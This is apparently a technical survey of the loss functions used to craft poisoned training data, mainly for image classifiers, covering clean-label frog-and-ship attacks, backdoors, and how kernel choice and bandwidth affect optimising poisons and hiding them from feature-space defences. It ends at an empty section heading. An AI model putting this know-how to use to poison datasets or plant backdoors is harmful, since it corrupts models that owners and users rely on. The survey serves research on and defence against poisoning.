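# Distribution-Matching Losses for Crafting Poisoned Training Data

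## Data poisoning and the objectives used to craft it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters, adds, removes or duplicates some of the training samples. The owner then trains the model as usual, and the finished model makes mistakes that serve the attacker. Researchers call the manipulated samples poisons. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first such attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to a model already in use.

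The threat is plausible because few organisations can inspect everything they train on. Developers gather millions of images from the web, where anyone can post them. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large public collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still indexed. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) give this result as a reason for concern.

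### The frog and the ships

In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested poisoning on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked two classes at random, frog and ship, and Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) used the same pair in *Bullseye Polytope* so that their results would be comparable. The victim, meaning whoever trains the model, takes a network already trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and adapts it with 500 more, fifty per class. The attacker slightly changes five of the fifty ship photographs and leaves their labels as they were. The target is a photograph of a frog that is outside the training set and that the attacker never alters. The attack succeeds if the adapted model classifies the target as a ship. Ideally, the attack doesn't change how the model classifies any other photograph.

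Five altered ship images can change how a classifier labels a target frog image by shifting the boundary between the two classes. In this kind of classifier, a feature extractor, written $\varphi$, turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features, and a linear classifier divides the feature space into one region per class. Because $\varphi$ is a complicated nonlinear function, small changes to the pixels can change the features a lot. The attacker can therefore adjust the five ships until their features lie close to, or around, those of the frog, although a person still sees ships. Training then fits the classifier to five points labelled "ship" where frogs normally fall, which shifts the boundary to include those points in the ship region. The target is not in the training set, so the training loss has no term that penalizes classifying it as a ship.

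Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, measured this shift in the decision boundary on a simpler task, classifying dogs versus fish. A single poisoned image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. Test accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a victim who checked overall accuracy would have noticed very little.

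### Goals, labels and knowledge

Surveys classify poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants, can change, and knows. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies them by goal, whether labels change, the attacker's knowledge, and how the victim trains. The frog case is an attack on integrity because it introduces one specific error and leaves the model otherwise usable. An availability attack would try to worsen the model's overall performance.

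It is also a clean-label attack, meaning its poisons carry labels that a human checker would accept. To keep the labels believable, researchers impose a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, usually a cap on how far any pixel value may move from the original. Aghakhani and colleagues set a generous budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that an attack with this budget made an image of an aeroplane extremely noisy, and they questioned whether some published "clean-label" poisons deserve the name. Their own benchmark allows 8/255, less than a third as much, and every attack they tested was weaker under that limit. Human inspection is still a weak safeguard. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators examined the products of 16 attacks and missed over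 86% of the poisons that had altered features and intact labels.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisons and shows only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The frog attack needs no trigger. Han and colleagues describe both attacks using a set $T$ of inputs that the attacker wants to receive a chosen label. $T$ contains a single image in the frog attack and every image bearing the trigger in a backdoor attack. A backdoor lets the attacker control the labels of far more inputs, but the attacker must modify those inputs once the model is in use. Wang and Luan use the term "targeted backdoor poisoning", while many other authors reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular unmodified inputs.

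Papers on single-target poisoning and papers on backdoors both report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. For single targets, the rate is the share of trials that succeed, where each trial normally has its own target, its own poisons and a newly trained classifier. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) counts a trial as a success only if the model gives the target the attacker's chosen label, so any other misclassification is a failure. For backdoors, the rate is the fraction of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label, as defined in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026). A rate of 50% could therefore mean that half of the single-target attacks failed, or that one backdoor works on half of the triggered inputs.

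Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim's network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and can compute its features exactly. Otherwise, the attacker trains one or more surrogate models and crafts poisons against those, hoping they will also work on the victim's network. They may not, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, two images with nearby features in one network may be far apart in another. In their main experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 surrogates with six architectures and tested the poisons on eight victim networks, two of which had architectures absent from the surrogates.

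Even "black-box" tests usually give the attacker considerable knowledge. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe that black-box attacks based on surrogates assume partial knowledge of the training data, the model or both. In the main frog experiments, the attacker knows the images used to train the victim's feature extractor, but not the other images used to adapt it.

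### How the victim trains

Three training set-ups recur in the experiments:

- In linear transfer learning, the victim freezes an existing feature extractor and trains only a new linear classifier on top of it.
- In end-to-end transfer learning, the victim starts from the same kind of extractor but fine-tunes it together with the new classifier.
- In training from scratch, the victim starts from random weights, and the extractor takes shape while the poisons are already in the data.

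Freezing the extractor $\varphi$ helps an attacker who works with features, because the classifier is then trained on the same features the attacker computed beforehand, and training can only move a linear boundary. In the dog and fish task, the classifier had 2,048 weights and 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that much of their perfect success rate was due to having more weights than images.

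When the victim retrains all layers, the network can fit a poison by changing its features instead of moving the decision boundary. Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poisoned frog against an aeroplane target in this setting and plotted the features before and after retraining. The boundary hardly moved. Retraining had altered the early layers, which moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs and left the target's where they were. In a related task, they reached about 60% success, but only by using about fifty poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. Poisoning a model trained from scratch is harder still, because the feature extractor is not yet trained when the poisons enter.

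The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues gives rough sizes for these effects. When poisons made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 85% of trials against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, in 8.5% against frozen extractors that the attacker did not know, and in 2.33% when the victim trained from scratch. Most of the drop thus came from the attacker not knowing the extractor, rather than from retraining. But on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, the same attack succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials. That figure rests on only 25 trials, but it is high enough to count against the claim that matching features can never work without a pre-trained extractor.

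### The bi-level problem

All these attacks share one underlying problem. Write $C$ for the clean training samples, $P$ for the poisons, $\theta$ for the weights of the model and $y_{adv}$ for the label that the attacker wants. Following the formulation of Huang and colleagues, and allowing for more than one target, the attacker would like to solve

$$
\min_{P}\ \sum_{x \in T} \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big(x,\, y_{adv};\, \theta^{*}(P)\big)
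\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{train}(C \cup P;\ \theta),
$$

with every poison $x_p$ within the budget of its original $x_b$, so that $\|x_p - x_b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is small when the model gives the attacker's answer. The problem is bi-level because one optimisation contains another: to score a set of five ships, the attacker must first know what model would result from training on them.

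Trying out candidates one by one would mean a full training run for each, so the attacker needs a gradient, a rule for how the final weights respond to a small change in a pixel. Calculus supplies one if training ends at a well-behaved minimum:

$$
\frac{\partial \theta^{*}}{\partial P} = -\left(\nabla^{2}_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{train}\right)^{-1} \nabla_{P} \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{train}.
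$$

The matrix to invert has one row and one column for every weight. ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, has about 11 million weights, so its matrix has more than $10^{14}$ entries. Approximate methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they still assume a well-behaved minimum, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, report that this problem limits attacks built on influence functions, which use the same inverse matrix to estimate the effect of a training sample.

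The alternative is to differentiate through every step of the training run. Huang and colleagues estimate that a complete run in their setting would take around 100,000 steps, and numerical error builds up along the way. The victim's starting weights and the order of the training batches are also random and unknown to the attacker, so $\theta^{*}(P)$ is not one fixed model, and more computing power would not change that. Poisons tuned too closely to one surrogate run tend to fail on the next. An exact solution is therefore out of reach for deep networks, and it would not be quite what the attacker needs. MetaPoison, the method of Huang and colleagues, computes only two training steps ahead and averages over many surrogates.

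### Cheaper losses

Most attackers in the literature replace the bi-level problem with a loss that they can compute on surrogates without simulating the victim's training.

A pairwise objective pulls the features of each poison towards those of one chosen sample, for instance by minimising $\|\varphi(x_p) - \varphi(x_t)\|^2$ for a target $x_t$. Shafahi and colleagues' Feature Collision attack is the best-known example.

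A distribution-matching loss compares the features of the poisons, taken as a set, with another set of features. The simplest version, mean matching, compares only the averages. Bullseye Polytope uses it to place the features of five poison ship images around those of a target frog image. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also measures other differences between the sets.

Gradient matching, the method used in the Witches' Brew attack, selects poisons whose ordinary training gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model to classify a target image of a frog as a ship.

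Zhao and colleagues divide poisoning algorithms into six families: heuristic, label-flipping, feature-space, bi-level, influence-based and generative. They list Bullseye Polytope among the feature-space attacks, and MetaPoison and Witches' Brew among the bi-level ones. Distribution matching is not a separate family, which is one reason work on it is scattered.

### Matching the target and matching clean data

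An attacker can use a distance $D$ between sets of features for two purposes. Minimising $D(\varphi(P), \varphi(T))$ moves the poisons $P$ towards the target $T$ to change the model's answer. Minimising $D(\varphi(P), \varphi(C_{ship}))$, where $C_{ship}$ stands for the clean ships, keeps the poisons among ordinary samples with the same label so that they are hard to find. The formula may be the same in both cases, but a small value means something different in each, and success at hiding the poisons is no evidence that the model will misclassify anything.

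The pixel budget limits what a person can see, but a defender may inspect features instead. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends doing so against clean-label attacks, because checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. One existing defence, Deep k-NN, flags a sample whose label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space, so five ships that sit among frogs are obvious candidates. In the frog case, effectiveness and concealment conflict, at least when attacker and defender look at the same layer, because the displacement that makes the attack work also makes the poisons detectable.

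Wang and Luan include concealment in their general formula by constraining the bi-level problem so that the poisons must reach a set level of similarity to the clean data. They allow distributional similarity as one of the measures. Zhao and colleagues also treat stealth as a dimension of an attack separate from its goal.

### Control of the data and control of training

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controls only the content of a few images, while the victim chooses the network, the layers to retrain and the length of training. NIST lists control of training data as one attacker capability, and control of the model and control of the source code as others. Cinà and colleagues describe a situation in which an attacker can have all three. A customer with little computing power hands a dataset to an outside firm, which trains the model, and the customer can check little more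 than the model's accuracy on held-out samples.

Matching losses are much easier to minimize when the attacker controls training. An attacker limited to data must treat $\varphi$ as given, or estimate it with surrogates, and can move features only by changing inputs within the budget. An attacker who runs the training can add the distance $D$ to the training loss and adjust $\varphi$ itself so that triggered and clean images have similar features. A good result in this setting does not show what someone could achieve by posting altered photographs online.

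## Maximum mean discrepancy and related distances as attack losses

The loss needs a formula for the distance $D$ between two sets of features, whether the attacker changes inputs or retrains the network. The set $Z$ contains the features $z_i = \varphi(x_i)$ of the $m$ poisons $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The set $R$ contains the reference features $r_1, \dots, r_n$, which stay fixed while the attacker adjusts the poisons. These come from the target images or, for concealment, from clean ship images.

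### From a kernel to a distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from statistics, where it helps to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, build it from a kernel $k(u,v)$, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Each valid kernel corresponds to a map $\psi$ into another space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, such that $k(u,v) = \langle \psi(u), \psi(v) \rangle$. Averaging $\psi$ over a set gives the set's mean embedding, a single point in that space. MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

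$$
\mathrm{MMD}(Z,R) = \|\mu_Z - \mu_R\|, \qquad \mu_Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \psi(z_i), \qquad \mu_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \psi(r_j).
$$

The name reflects an equivalent definition. Among all functions in the kernel's space with norm at most 1, find the one whose average over $Z$ exceeds its average over $R$ by the most. The gap between the averages is the MMD, and the function that attains it is the witness function. Up to a constant factor, it is

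$$
w(u) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m k(z_j,u) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n k(r_j,u),
$$

which is high where poisons are relatively dense and low where references are.

Nobody has to compute $\psi$. Expanding the squared distance leaves only kernel values:

$$
\mathrm{MMD}^2(Z,R) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(z_i,r_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(r_i,r_j).
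$$

The three terms are the average similarity among poisons, twice the average similarity between poisons and references, and the average similarity among references. The last term is constant during an attack.

The most common kernel is the Gaussian, $k(u,v) = \exp(-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, with bandwidth $\sigma$. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared difference between two smoothed density estimates is a special case of MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD squared is proportional to the integrated squared difference between the densities obtained by blurring each set of points with a Gaussian of width $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$.

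The sample formula counts each point's similarity to itself, which biases the value upwards. If five poisons and fifty references were drawn independently from one distribution, the expected value of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ under a Gaussian kernel would be $(1/5 + 1/50)(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the average similarity of two independent draws. For $\kappa = 0.6$ this is about 0.09, so a value of that size is not evidence that the poisons differ in distribution from the references. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimator, which omits the terms with $i=j$, divides the sums by $m(m-1)$ and $n(n-1)$, and can be negative. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (2015) uses the unbiased form as a training loss. For a Gaussian kernel the choice hardly matters to an attacker, because the unbiased form multiplies the term among poisons by $m/(m-1)$,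 or 1.25 for five poisons, without changing its shape. The formulas below use the biased form.

### The gradient and its two forces

To lower the loss, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the features of one poison. Write $\nabla_1 k$ for the derivative of the kernel in its first argument. Then

$$
\nabla_{z_i}\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^m \nabla_1 k(z_i,z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla_1 k(z_i,r_j) = \frac{2}{m}\,\nabla w(z_i),
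$$

so gradient descent moves each poison downhill on the witness function. For a Gaussian kernel the downhill direction is

$$
-\nabla_{z_i}\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \underbrace{\frac{2}{mn\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^n k(z_i,r_j)\,(r_j - z_i)}_{\text{attraction to the references}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2}{m^2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^m k(z_i,z_j)\,(z_i - z_j)}_{\text{repulsion among poisons}}.
$$

*Generative Moment Matching Networks* (Li, Swersky and Zemel, 2015) derived this gradient to train a network that generates images. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow* (Arbel, Salim and colleagues, 2019) describes the same two parts as physical potentials. The references create a potential that acts on every particle, and the particles interact through a second potential, which uses the same kernel with the opposite sign.

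The chain rule carries the force on the features back to the pixels:

$$
\nabla_{x_i}\mathrm{MMD}^2 = J_\varphi(x_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_i}\mathrm{MMD}^2,
$$

where $J_\varphi(x_i)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation computes the product without writing out the matrix. Li and colleagues pass the gradient on to the weights of their generator. An attacker who controls only data stops at the pixels. Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, whose attacker runs the training, use the gradient of MMD to change $\varphi$ itself.

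For the data-only attacker, the pixel budget and the Jacobian limit how the two forces can move a poison's features. The forces may push the features of a ship image in a direction that no small change to its pixels can produce. The poison then stops changing even though a nonzero force still acts on its features.

### What happens without the repulsion

An attacker could simplify the loss by keeping only the similarity between poisons and references:

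$$
L_{\text{attract}} = -\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m q(z_i), \qquad q(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n k(r_j,u).
$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $q$ is a kernel density estimate of the references, up to a constant factor. Minimising $L_{\text{attract}}$ therefore moves each poison towards a place where references are dense, regardless of where the other poisons are. Poisons that start on the slopes of the same density peak all converge to its top. Because no term in the loss penalises crowding, five poisons may all settle on the most common kind of frog and leave the other frogs uncovered. Beta Poisoning, an attack on simpler classifiers, maximises a density estimate of this kind.

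The repulsion between poisons makes the loss a comparison of distributions rather than just a search for dense regions. Once one poison is at a density peak, there is less benefit in placing another there.

### What each kernel compares

The linear kernel, $k(u,v) = u^\top v$, corresponds to $\psi(u) = u$. The mean embedding is then the ordinary mean, and MMD reduces to mean matching, with $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \|\bar z - \bar r\|^2$. Any two sets with the same mean have distance zero, whatever their spread or shape.

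The quadratic kernel, $k(u,v) = (1 + u^\top v)^2$, adds second moments:

$$
\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\|\bar z - \bar r\|^2 + \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j r_j^\top\Big\|_F^2 .
$$

The subscript $F$ means squaring all entries of the matrix and adding them up. The value is zero when the two sets have the same means, variances and correlations, even if they differ in every other respect.

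A Gaussian kernel's Taylor expansion has terms of every order, so minimising MMD with this kernel amounts to matching all moments, as Li and colleagues put it. The kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. A quadratic kernel gives a distance of zero between them, apart from sampling error. With a Gaussian kernel, the witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between.

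A one-dimensional example makes these differences concrete. Let the reference features be $-1$ and $+1$, and let both poisons sit at 0. The means agree, so the linear MMD squared is 0. The second moments are 0 and 1, so the quadratic MMD squared is 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the poisons have similarity 1 to each other, each poison has similarity $e^{-1/2}$ to each reference, and the two references have similarity $e^{-2}$ to each other. This gives

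$$
\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 1 - 2e^{-1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + e^{-2}\right) \approx 1 - 1.213 + 0.568 \approx 0.355 .
$$

Moving the poisons to $-1$ and $+1$ brings all three values to 0. The last two kernels give different results for four poisons at $-\sqrt2$, 0, 0 and $\sqrt2$. Like the references, these poisons have mean 0 and second moment 1, so their distance from the references is 0 under the quadratic kernel, but it is about 0.036 under the Gaussian kernel.

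A kernel that ignores some differences can suit an attacker with a narrow goal. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) uses MMD in an attack on Bayesian inference. It compares draws of a model's parameters from the posterior, the distribution that the analyst infers from the data, rather than features of poisons. The attacker deletes or duplicates observations until the posterior resembles a chosen one. With a Gaussian kernel, the attacker has to describe the whole desired posterior. With a linear kernel on a few summaries, such as the mean of one regression coefficient, the squared MMD is the sum of squared errors in those summaries, so the attacker doesn't have to specify the rest of the posterior.

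### A flat spot in the loss

Gradient descent can also stall in this example. With both poisons at 0, the repulsion vanishes because $z_1 - z_2 = 0$, and the equally strong attractions to $-1$ and $+1$ cancel. The Gaussian gradient is therefore exactly zero, although the loss is 0.355. Placing the poisons at $-0.1$ and $+0.1$ lowers the loss to about 0.345, and $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ lower it to about 0.164.

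Arbel and colleagues study this problem in general for points that can move freely. Small enough gradient steps always decrease the MMD, but the process may converge to a suboptimal arrangement because the loss is not convex in the positions of the points. They propose injecting noise into the gradient. In the two-point example, any random nudge that separates the poisons is enough, since the repulsion then pushes them further apart. Five different ship photographs will rarely start with identical features, but nearly identical features can still slow progress.

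Li and colleagues minimise MMD rather than its square because the squared loss flattens out as MMD approaches zero. Taking the root divides the gradient by $2\,\mathrm{MMD}$, which speeds up the last part of the descent. It does not help at points where the squared loss has zero gradient but the MMD is nonzero, because the gradient is still zero after the division.

### Bandwidth and vanishing gradients

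Symmetry is a special case. A more common cause of a tiny gradient is a bandwidth that is too small for the distances involved. For one poison and one reference a distance $\delta$ apart, the strength of the attraction is proportional to

$$
\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).
$$

If $\delta$ is ten times $\sigma$, the exponential factor is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the loss has almost no gradient to move the poison even though it is far from where it should be. In *A Gradient Flow Perspective on Minimum MMD Estimation*, Kang, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) attribute the robustness of MMD to bounded kernels, which limit how much a single outlier can change it. This property is a drawback for an attacker because the poisons often start as outliers relative to the references.

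High-dimensional features make small bandwidths especially harmful. If features have 512 coordinates that vary independently with standard deviation 1, two random feature vectors are about 32 apart. Their similarity is about 0.61 with $\sigma = 32$, but around $10^{-222}$ with $\sigma = 1$, which rounds to zero in single precision.

The median heuristic chooses a bandwidth of this second kind by setting $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs of points, usually after pooling the two sets. In the two-point example, the six pairwise distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the heuristic gives the bandwidth of 1 used above. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), $\sigma^2$ is roughly twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates if the median is close to the mean. The bandwidth therefore grows with the square root of the dimension. *On the High-dimensional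 Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) cites experiments in which tests based on MMD detected differences poorly when the bandwidth grew more slowly than that. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) points out that the heuristic is popular but has little theory behind it.

These results concern statistical tests, and a bandwidth that works well for a test may work poorly for an attack. With five poisons and fifty references, 1,225 of the 1,485 pairs contain two references, so the median distance mostly reflects the spacing of the references. If the poisons start five times that distance from the references, their similarity to the references is about four millionths, and the gradient is again close to zero.

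A very large bandwidth creates a different problem, which is that the loss barely reflects differences in spread. When $\sigma$ is much larger than every distance, the squared Gaussian MMD is approximately $\|\bar z - \bar r\|^2/\sigma^2$, the mean-matching loss divided by $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 10$ in the two-point example, the loss for two poisons at 0 falls from 0.355 to 0.00007. Moving both to $+1$, which shifts their mean, gives 0.0099. The kernel is still characteristic, but an optimiser could easily fail to correct differences that contribute so little to the loss.

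The best bandwidth thus depends on how far the poisons still have to travel. For a single poison and a single reference, the attraction is strongest at $\sigma = \delta/\sqrt2$. Galashov, de Bortoli and Gretton (2024), in *Deep MMD Gradient Flow without adversarial training*, solved the corresponding problem for two Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions whose means are $\delta$ apart and whose coordinates have standard deviation $s$. They used a kernel multiplied by $\sigma^{-d}$ and found the largest gradient at

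$$
\sigma^{*} = \sqrt{\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\delta^2}{d+2} - 2s^2\right)} .
$$

The exact figure depends on that extra factor, but the best bandwidth also shrinks in their setting as the distributions approach each other. Kang and colleagues therefore start with a large bandwidth, which smooths the loss, and reduce it step by step. They prove that freely moving points reach the reference distribution under such a schedule if the gradient never becomes too small relative to the remaining distance. The flat spot in the two-point example violates this condition. The proof also assumes that points can move freely, which poisons under a pixel budget cannot do.

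A simpler option is to sum several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. Li and colleagues found that five or more kernels, with bandwidths such as 1, 5 and 10, were enough for their generator. The wide kernels provide a gradient when samples are far apart, and the narrow ones capture fine differences when samples are close together. Xia and colleagues also use a sum of Gaussians and compare it with single Gaussian and linear kernels.

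### The link to pairwise losses

To extend a pairwise objective to sets, an attacker could minimise the average squared distance over all pairs of a poison and a reference. To compare this loss with mean matching, write

$$
z_i - r_j = (z_i - \bar z) + (\bar z - \bar r) - (r_j - \bar r),
$$

square both sides and average over all pairs. The cross terms drop out, because deviations from a mean average to zero. This leaves

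$$
\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^n \|z_i - r_j\|^2 = \|\bar z - \bar r\|^2 + V_Z + V_R, \qquad V_Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \|z_i - \bar z\|^2,
$$

with $V_R$ defined in the same way. $V_Z$ is the total variance of the poisons, summed over all coordinates, and $V_R$ is constant. Minimising the average over all pairs therefore matches the means and also shrinks the spread of the poisons, ideally to a single point at the centre of the references. Mean matching leaves the spread free.

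In the two-point example, the all-pairs loss is 1 when both poisons are at 0 and 2 when they are at $-1$ and $+1$. A perfect copy of the reference set therefore has a higher loss than two poisons at the midpoint, where there are no references. This makes the all-pairs loss a poor choice for an attacker who wants to imitate a varied set of clean images.

The unbiased estimator has the opposite problem when the kernel is linear. It equals $\|\bar z - \bar r\|^2 - V_Z/(m-1) - V_R/(n-1)$, so an attacker minimising it could keep lowering the loss by scattering the poisons, up to the limit set by the pixel budget. The biased estimator does not have this problem.

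Matching a single target $t$, as in the frog attack, simplifies all these losses. The all-pairs loss becomes

$$
\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\|z_i - t\|^2 = \|\bar z - t\|^2 + V_Z,
$$

which applies the feature term of Feature Collision to several poisons at once. It is zero only if every poison has the same features as the target. The Gaussian MMD has the same minimum: it is zero only when all the poisons coincide with $t$, because a characteristic kernel distinguishes a single point from any set with some spread. The repulsion does not prevent this, since it disappears when the poisons meet. With a linear kernel, the loss is $\|\bar z - t\|^2$, and only the mean of the poisons has to reach the target. Bullseye Polytope minimises this last quantity, divided by $\|t\|^2$ and averaged over the surrogate networks.

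The linear and Gaussian losses behave differently when two poisons are at $-1$ and $+1$ and the target is at 0. The linear loss is already 0, so the poisons do not move. The Gaussian loss with bandwidth 1 is 0.355, as before, because MMD is symmetric in its two sets, but this time its gradient is not zero. The poison at $+1$ is pulled towards the target with a strength of about 0.61 and pushed away from the other poison with a strength of about 0.14, so it moves towards the target.

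The choice of kernel matters because of the pixel budget. A single ship may be unable to reach the frog's features within $\varepsilon$, but the average of five ships' features can still match them if the ships miss in different directions. With one target, the richer kernel therefore imposes a stricter requirement, and the mathematics does not imply that meeting it makes the attack work better.

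### Other distances between sets

The energy distance uses plain distances where MMD uses a kernel:

$$
\mathrm{ED}^2(Z,R) = \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\|z_i - r_j\| - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\|z_i - z_j\| - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|r_i - r_j\| .
$$

The term between the sets has a plus sign here, the reverse of its sign in MMD, because distances grow as similarities fall. Xia and colleagues print the formula with all its signs reversed, so their version is never positive and minimising it would drive the two sets apart. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that the energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel. This kernel can be $k(u,v) = \|u-c\| + \|v-c\| - \|u-v\|$ for any fixed point $c$, since the terms with $c$ cancel. It has no bandwidth to choose, and each reference attracts each poison with the same strength however far apart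 they are.

The sliced Wasserstein distance relies on the fact that comparing points on a line is easy. For two sets of equal size on a line, the cheapest way to move one onto the other is to sort both and match them in order. In higher dimensions, one projects both sets onto a random direction $\theta$, a vector of length 1, solves the problem on that line, and averages over directions. For $m = n$,

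$$
\mathrm{SW}_2^2(Z,R) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \left(\theta^\top z_{(i)} - \theta^\top r_{(i)}\right)^2\right],
$$

where $(i)$ denotes the $i$-th smallest value after projection. Sets of different sizes require a comparison of quantiles instead. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, reviews the theory and lists backdoor attacks among its applications. This distance also needs no bandwidth, but the attacker must decide how many directions to sample. If the sets differ only by a shift of length $\delta$, the average is $\delta^2/d$. In 512 dimensions most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift and carry little information about it.

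A third approach fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fits. With means $\bar z$ and $\bar r$ and covariance matrices $S_Z$ and $S_R$, it is

$$
\mathrm{KL} = \frac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(S_R^{-1}S_Z) + (\bar z - \bar r)^\top S_R^{-1}(\bar z - \bar r) - d + \ln\frac{\det S_R}{\det S_Z}\right].
$$

Like the quadratic kernel, this formula uses only means and covariances. Unlike MMD, it is not symmetric, and it fails for small sets. Five poisons vary in at most four directions around their mean, so in 512 dimensions $\det S_Z$ is zero and the divergence is infinite. With fifty references, $S_R$ has no inverse. The attacker has to add a constant to the matrices' diagonals or keep only each coordinate's variance, which discards the correlations.

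Finally, the attacker can train a discriminator, a classifier $h$ that estimates the probability that a feature vector belongs to the references. The distance is the discriminator's best achievable score:

$$
D_{\text{disc}}(Z,R) = \max_h\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \ln h(r_j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \ln\big(1 - h(z_i)\big)\right] + \ln 4 .
$$

The constant makes the value 0 when the sets are identical. MMD also involves finding the function that best separates two sets, but with a fixed kernel this is the witness function, which needs no training. The discriminator can adapt to whatever difference remains, but the attacker must alternate between retraining it and moving the poisons. An unrestricted discriminator can memorise five poisons. Its score then stays at the maximum until the poisons exactly overlap the references, so the attacker gets no useful gradient.

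Li, Chang and colleagues (2017) take an intermediate approach in *MMD GAN*. They keep the MMD formula but train the kernel, which generated better images than a fixed Gaussian kernel did. Galashov and colleagues note that when the kernel is trained to maximise the MMD, the witness function must also stay smooth, so they penalise steep gradients during training.

The table gives each loss in the two-point example for three placements of the poisons. The references are at $-1$ and $+1$, the Gaussian bandwidth is 1, and the discriminator is unrestricted.

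| Loss | Both at 0 | $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ | $-1$ and $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MMD squared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic MMD squared | 1 | 0.563 | 0 |
| Gaussian MMD squared | 0.355 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Gaussian attraction only | −1.213 | −1.207 | −1.135 |
| All-pairs squared distance | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Energy distance squared | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sliced Wasserstein squared | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| KL between fitted Gaussians | infinite | 0.318 | 0 |
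| Unrestricted discriminator | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |

The attraction-only loss and the all-pairs loss are lowest in the first column, where the poisons are all at the same point and no reference is there. The energy distance and the sliced Wasserstein distance begin to fall as soon as the poisons separate. If the poisons are at $-a$ and $+a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the squared distances are $1-a$ and $(1-a)^2$ respectively, and both have a nonzero slope at $a = 0$. The Gaussian MMD has zero slope there.

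## What a small distance does and does not guarantee

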